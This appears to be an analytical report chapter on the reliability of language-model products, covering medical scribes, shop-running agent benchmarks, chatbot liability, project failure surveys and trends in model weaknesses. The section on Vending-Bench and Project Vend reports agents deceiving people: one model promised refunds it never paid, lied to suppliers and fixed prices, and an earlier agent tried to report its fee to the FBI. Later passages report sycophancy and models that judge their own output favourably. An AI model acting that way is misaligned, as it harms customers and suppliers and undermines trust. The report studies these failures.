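An AI scribe records a medical appointment, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the note for the patient's record. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it. Because the doctor can compare the draft with a fresh memory of the appointment, checking it is much quicker than checking a legal memo.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 doctors at UCLA. One group used a scribe from the company Nabla, another used Microsoft's, and a third worked as usual. Doctors with Nabla's scribe spent 9.5% less time on each note than those working as usual, while the difference for Microsoft's was too small to distinguish from chance.

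The 9.5% reduction in writing time is an average over all visits, although the doctors used the scribe in only about 30% of them. If the scribe made no difference to the other visits, it saved roughly a third of the writing time in the visits where they used it. But doctors may have chosen the visits that suited it best, so wider use might save less time per visit.

These figures include the time doctors spent correcting drafts, which many vendors' estimates leave out, but they don't show whether the doctors corrected enough. Participants reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

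In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 12,999 sentences from 450 medical notes written by a language model. The doctors found unsupported content in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Some of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that makes an AI scribe.

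The notes averaged 29 sentences, so about 17% of them would contain at least one serious invention if the errors were spread at random. The true share is probably lower, because the study tried different prompts and some produced far more errors than others. The model also left out 3.45% of the relevant content. A doctor is more likely to overlook an omission than an invention, because an omission leaves no wrong sentence in the draft to notice.

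Errors can also start in speech recognition. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used transcription model, invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of recordings. A second model that compares the note with the transcript will miss the invented text, because it appears in both. Detecting it requires the recording or someone who was present.

Scribes therefore seem viable as assistants that save a modest amount of time, with a professional responsible for every note. The evidence doesn't support adding drafts to the record unread. A missed drug allergy could do harm that far outweighs the minute or two the doctor saves.

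### Agents that run a shop

Vending-Bench, from the start-up Andon Labs, tests how well an agent can run a vending-machine business over months of simulated trading with no one signing off each decision. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, orders stock by email and sets prices.

In the first version of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In one failed run, the agent acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, couldn't restock, and tried to close the business. When the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

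Newer models earned much more on Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished with an average of about $570, Claude Opus 4.5 with about $5,000 and, in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000. Andon Labs found that some of Opus 4.6's profit came from misconduct. The model promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with competing machines, it also arranged to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. A score based on profit rewards such conduct, even though a real business might later face legal penalties for it.

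Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, in spring 2025, an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost more than $200 of its initial $1,000 in about a month. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It also turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that would have cost it about $15.

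For the second phase, Anthropic moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5 and rebuilt the scaffold. Claudius got a record of what each item had cost, a customer database and better web search. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were realistic. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic considered the compulsory procedures one of the most useful changes. Because it changed the model and the scaffold together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

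Anthropic also added a second agent to act as chief executive and keep Claudius disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on Claude, so they probably shared the tendency to please that had caused the trouble.

Customers could still talk the agents into bad decisions. Claudius was willing to sign a contract to buy onions in the future at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Wall Street Journal journalists with a similar machine in their newsroom persuaded it to give away its stock and buy a PlayStation. They also forged a document in which its board suspended the chief executive. The machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

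The losses were small because the budgets were small, and people from Andon Labs did the physical work and watched what happened. Even the profitable weeks don't show that the shop met the viability condition, because its profits would also have to cover the cost of the model and the people who supervised it.

### Who pays for a mistake

A company that lets customers use a model will usually be held responsible for what the model tells them. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada later refused his claim on those grounds.

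Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, for a total of about C$812 including interest and fees.

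The decision is a limited precedent because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot was also in use before ChatGPT's release and may not have used a large language model. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, and under that reasoning a disclaimer or a link to the correct rule is a weak defence.

For a business deciding whether to use a chatbot, the damage from a wrong answer therefore includes whatever the customer loses by relying on it. The airline can afford a single award of C$812, but it could owe millions if the chatbot gave the same wrong answer to 10,000 customers.

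Insurers worry about this kind of shared error. In 2025, an executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that causes thousands of losses at once. The newspaper also reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business's general liability policy may therefore no longer cover what its chatbot says.

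Some insurers sell separate cover for AI products. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI product performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This policy covers deterioration better than ordinary error. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time at the assessment and stays that accurate, the business may have to bear the cost of the wrong answers itself.

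### Why AI projects fail

Surveys often report that most AI projects fail, but they differ in what they count as a failure, and few measure reliability.

The most quoted figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from MIT's Project NANDA, which reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It draws on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 public projects. Sixty percent of organisations had considered a tool built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into use with a lasting effect on productivity or profit. The 95% therefore includes many organisations that never tried such a tool. Among organisations that ran a pilot, about one in four succeeded.

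The same report found that about 40% of organisations had deployed general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. It attributes many failures to tools that don't retain feedback or fit into existing work. These product faults are different from giving wrong answers. Project NANDA also develops technology for connecting AI agents, which gives it an interest in that diagnosis.

S&P Global Market Intelligence surveyed about 1,000 companies in North America and Europe in 2025 and found that 42% had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. Companies most often named cost, data privacy and security as obstacles. The sample is much larger than MIT's, but the survey relies on managers' own explanations. The 42% would also include any company that started ten cheap experiments and kept only the best two.

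Gartner, a consultancy, predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. It cited rising costs, unclear business value and poor risk controls.

In 2024, the research organisation RAND interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. The most common cause they described was that managers misunderstood or badly explained the problem they wanted AI to solve. They also cited a lack of suitable data and problems that were too hard for the technology. The interviews covered machine learning in general, not just language models, and people who build systems may be inclined to blame the managers who commission them.

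None of these studies can show what share of projects failed because the model made too many errors. Unreliability may also have caused some of the failures attributed to other problems. If a company has to pay someone to check every answer, the project's accounts will show a high cost, and a manager may report that the business value was unclear. To separate the causes, a researcher would need the error rate at the time of cancellation, the error rate at which the product would have broken even, and the number of people who wanted to use it.

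## Whether better models remove the problem

A product that loses money with this year's model may break even with next year's, because the builder can often replace the model and keep everything else. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much reliability improves as models become more capable.

### The case for a lasting barrier

In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that language models are still unreliable and follow instructions poorly. He grants that they may be improving, but says the improvement may be too slow to justify the trillions of dollars companies are investing.

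Marcus's evidence is fairly weak. It includes studies of poor returns on AI projects, but these seldom measure error rates. It also includes companies, such as Klarna, that rehired people after making big claims about AI, but Klarna says it gave its chatbot more work too. Marcus allows that some future kind of AI may do better, so his claim is about today's technology.

The fuller argument has three premises, which different people defend:

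- Models produce likely text, which may be false. Ackermann and Emanuilov hold this view and conclude that a model needs an outside component to check its facts.
- Training can't cover every rare case. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that products in real use run into many "pockets of behavior that need patching". He doubted that models generalise well enough to handle them all unaided.
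- Each further cut in the error rate is harder than the last. This is the usual reading of what Karpathy calls the "march of nines".

Language models do produce likely text, but that doesn't imply any particular error rate. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 99.9999% would still be producing likely text. Proofs that every model must fail on some question don't give an error rate either.

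The premise about rare cases is stronger, since no model can work out a stranger's birthday. But a search may find it, and a more capable model can reason through some situations its training never covered.

### The march of nines

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. Karpathy claims that every nine takes the same amount of work. Going from 90% to 99% removes 90 failures per 1,000 attempts, while going from 99% to 99.9% removes only nine. If both steps take the same amount of work, removing each failure takes ten times as much work in the second step, which is why people often say that progress gets harder.

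Karpathy drew this lesson from self-driving cars. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck in 1986. In about 2014 Karpathy took a faultless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car and thought the technology was nearly ready. His team at Tesla then gained two or three nines of reliability in about five years, with more to go. In late 2025 he considered self-driving far from finished, because driverless cars were few and uneconomical. He also believed that remote staff helped the cars more than passengers realised, though he didn't know how much.

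Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, objected to the comparison. He argued that self-driving teams spent years on basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start, so putting a model to work in a new field might be more like taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because models still have many gaps. He did agree that software spreads more easily than cars, since another copy of a model costs far less than another vehicle.

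Karpathy thinks mistakes can matter more in software than on the road, because one security flaw can expose millions of people's records. Agents also work in large numbers. Patel said a human driver makes one mistake every seven years. If each of 1,000 agents made one serious mistake per seven years of work, the company running them would see one about every two and a half days.

Under Karpathy's rule, progress is slow but need not stop, and he called himself optimistic. At Tesla's pace of 20 to 30 months per nine, going from 90% to 99.999% reliability would take roughly seven to ten years.

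Speech recognition took even longer. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that many researchers in the 1990s thought natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and kept saying so for decades. Bill Gates's public predictions for when speech recognition would become mainstream ranged from 2002 to 2015. Meeting those expectations took nearly thirty years and a completely different technology. This supports the view that the barrier came from the method and that a new method can remove such a barrier.

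The histories of self-driving cars and speech recognition are not a reliable basis for forecasting when language models will become dependable. People choose these comparisons because both technologies are famous for taking longer than expected. A comparison with a technology that became dependable quickly would suggest a shorter wait.

### The reply that capability brings reliability

One view is that agents will become reliable as their accuracy approaches 100%, because an agent that completes every task is also perfectly consistent and can be fully confident without being wrong.

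The growth in time horizons partly supports the argument. In the simplest version of METR's curve, doubling an agent's 50% horizon roughly halves its failure rate on tasks much shorter than the horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, agents gain about one nine of reliability a year on those tasks, around twice Tesla's pace. But nobody has shown that the curve holds where failures are rare, and some failures don't depend on a task's length.

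Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would have no reliability problem, but call this argument "practically vacuous". Similarly, a classifier that never made a mistake couldn't be unfair to any group, but researchers still measure fairness because real classifiers make mistakes. Today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore differ in whether their failures are predictable.

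This is a good reason to measure reliability separately, but it doesn't show that reliability will stay low on a given job. Researchers deliberately make benchmarks harder, while a furniture shop's refund requests may be much the same every year. On such a job, an agent could come close enough to perfect accuracy for the capability argument to hold.

The Princeton measurements partly support both sides, because calibration and safety improved much more than consistency did. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and safety, but can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private. If the researchers are right, some gains in reliability come from training specifically for it, and more capable models won't necessarily have them.

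### How long published weaknesses last

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested how well 50 widely cited findings about language models hold up in newer models. For each finding, they ran the same setup on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend line by release date and compared its estimate of the effect at the end of September 2026 with the effect in the original paper.

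| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired (a fifth of the original effect or less) | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters; inventing references; missing facts in the middle of a long text |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Losing track of instructions over several messages; inventing software packages; errors in specialist fields |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praise that follows the user's preference; judges favouring their own output; uneven "random" numbers |

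Some newer models invent far fewer references than older ones did. In 2023, 55% of the references in literature reviews by ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the two models rarely invented references, though some other models still invent them. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, warns that published weaknesses often describe retired models. One example is an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI from tests of GPT-4o.

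According to the Russian magazine article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Губайловский, 2026), model weaknesses that have since disappeared lasted about 16 months on average after publication. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within six weeks, while a stereotype of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. The average excludes weaknesses that remain, so it understates how long weaknesses last. Two years after publication, about 60% of weaknesses were still noticeable.

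An expired weakness may also still be too common for a product. Under Queen and Zou's rule, a fake-reference rate of 55% would count as expired once it fell to 11%, but a lawyer couldn't file briefs with one invented reference in nine. The best models' actual fake-reference rates fell much lower.

The cause of the improvement is uncertain as well. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson says AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems." Developers are most likely to have noticed the widely cited weaknesses, so these may disappear sooner than weaknesses nobody has written about. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), which also compares generations of models, adds that published test questions can end up in training data. It cautions that newer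 models differ from older ones in both size and training method, so a trend by release date can't show which of these made the difference.

The weaknesses that grew as models improved count against the view that capability is enough. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the chatbot was praising even harmful ideas. The company admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate ratings in training. A more capable model trained towards the wrong goal may get better at pleasing people. But newer models are much less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, so not every form of flattery is growing.

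Models used as judges increasingly prefer their own output. If a product uses one copy of a model to check another, this preference could make the check less useful even as the model's own work improves.

### Whether a falling error rate reaches a floor

Suppose a model gets 10% of requests wrong and each new generation halves that rate. The error rate never reaches zero, but it eventually falls below any limit a business might set. Each additional nine of reliability requires a tenfold cut in errors, or about 3.3 halvings. If generations arrive at regular intervals, each nine takes the same amount of time, as in Karpathy's march of nines.

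Now suppose that 0.5% of requests fail for reasons a better model can't fix, and only the other errors halve.

| Halvings | Error rate without a floor | Error rate with a 0.5% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 1.69% |
| 6 | 0.16% | 0.65% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.51% |

The columns are hard to tell apart at first. Even after three halvings, a tester would need about 5,500 runs to distinguish 1.69% from 1.25%. Several years of steady improvement are therefore weak evidence that no floor exists.

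Wrong or missing information can cause a floor. The shop's database may list the wrong guarantee, or a customer may not say which of two orders to cancel. A more capable model might notice that something is missing and ask, but it can't correct a record that looks normal. Mistakes in a test's answer key can also make a model appear to have reached a floor.

Whether a floor on the error rate matters depends on how much mistakes cost. In the earlier example of a request that costs $5 to handle, the model breaks even at an error rate of 0.9% if a mistake costs $500, and it can still reach that rate with the floor. If a mistake costs $5,000, the break-even rate is 0.09%. Seven halvings of the error rate would be enough to reach that if there were no floor, but the floor puts it out of reach, so the business needs a check outside the model.

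### Harder work and lighter checks

People may use a better model for harder work and so see no fewer failures. In the simplest version of METR's curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours fails 5.9% of one-hour tasks. If its horizon doubles, it fails only 3.0% of them. But if its users then give it two-hour tasks, it fails 5.9% of those, and each failure wastes twice as much work.

People do seem to be delegating more. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) says coding agents got "really good" in November 2025, and notes that the code contributions of Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, rose sharply from December. Lütke is only one person, and a count of contributions doesn't show whether the work got harder. OpenAI's reports that its researchers are delegating increasingly complex tasks are better evidence.

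Harder tasks can also make failures more difficult to catch. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' calibration and discrimination both got slightly worse as tasks got harder, so a builder who uses stated confidence to flag doubtful cases will miss more of them. They also cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. That concern could persist even as models improve if people keep using them for harder work.

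Businesses still benefit from the improvement. A business that keeps its agent on one-hour tasks gets a lower failure rate, and one that moves to longer tasks presumably does so because they are worth more.

Lighter checking is dangerous because it can undo a model's improvement without anyone choosing that. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and its reviewer, who now rarely finds anything, goes from catching 90% of errors to catching 50%. The share of output that is still wrong after review stays at 0.5%. If the reviewer stops checking altogether, that share doubles to 1%.

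The spread of fake references in research papers shows how growing use and weak checks can outweigh improvements in models. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. Their number rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Reviewers may never have checked references closely, so the audit doesn't show that they became less careful as errors got rarer.

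The 2025 total comes from papers that researchers wrote with older models, so it is compatible with the near-zero rates that Queen and Zou found. The number of fake references also depends on how many references people generate, so a tenfold fall in the error rate would leave that number unchanged if use grew tenfold. New court cases involving invented citations fell during 2026, which suggests that, at least in law, better models and tools may now be reducing errors faster than use is growing.

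### Where the predictions differ

News of agents failing at ambitious new tasks doesn't help settle the dispute. Both sides expect such failures, because people will keep trying agents on work at the edge of what the agents can do.

A better test would be to run each new model thousands of times on a fixed set of ordinary tasks, with the faulty ones removed. The tasks would have to be private so that developers couldn't fix those particular failures. If reliability follows from capability, the error rate should keep falling by a similar proportion with each generation. If there is a lasting barrier, the error rate should level off while the models keep improving at harder work.

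Queen and Zou's 17 weakened findings offer a quicker but less strict test. If the capability argument is right, most of them will expire within a few years, including those about errors in specialist fields. If the barrier argument is right, errors involving rare facts and unusual situations will stop declining before then. Because the findings are public, a fall in errors would be weaker evidence than a fall on private tasks, but a lasting plateau would be hard to reconcile with the capability argument.

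The two sides also disagree about staffing for jobs that agents already do. If more capable models are enough to make agents reliable, companies should be able to stop reviewing an agent's work without more mistakes reaching customers, even if the job stays the same. Otherwise, people will still be handling the rare cases years from now, perhaps out of customers' sight, as Karpathy thinks they do for driverless cars.
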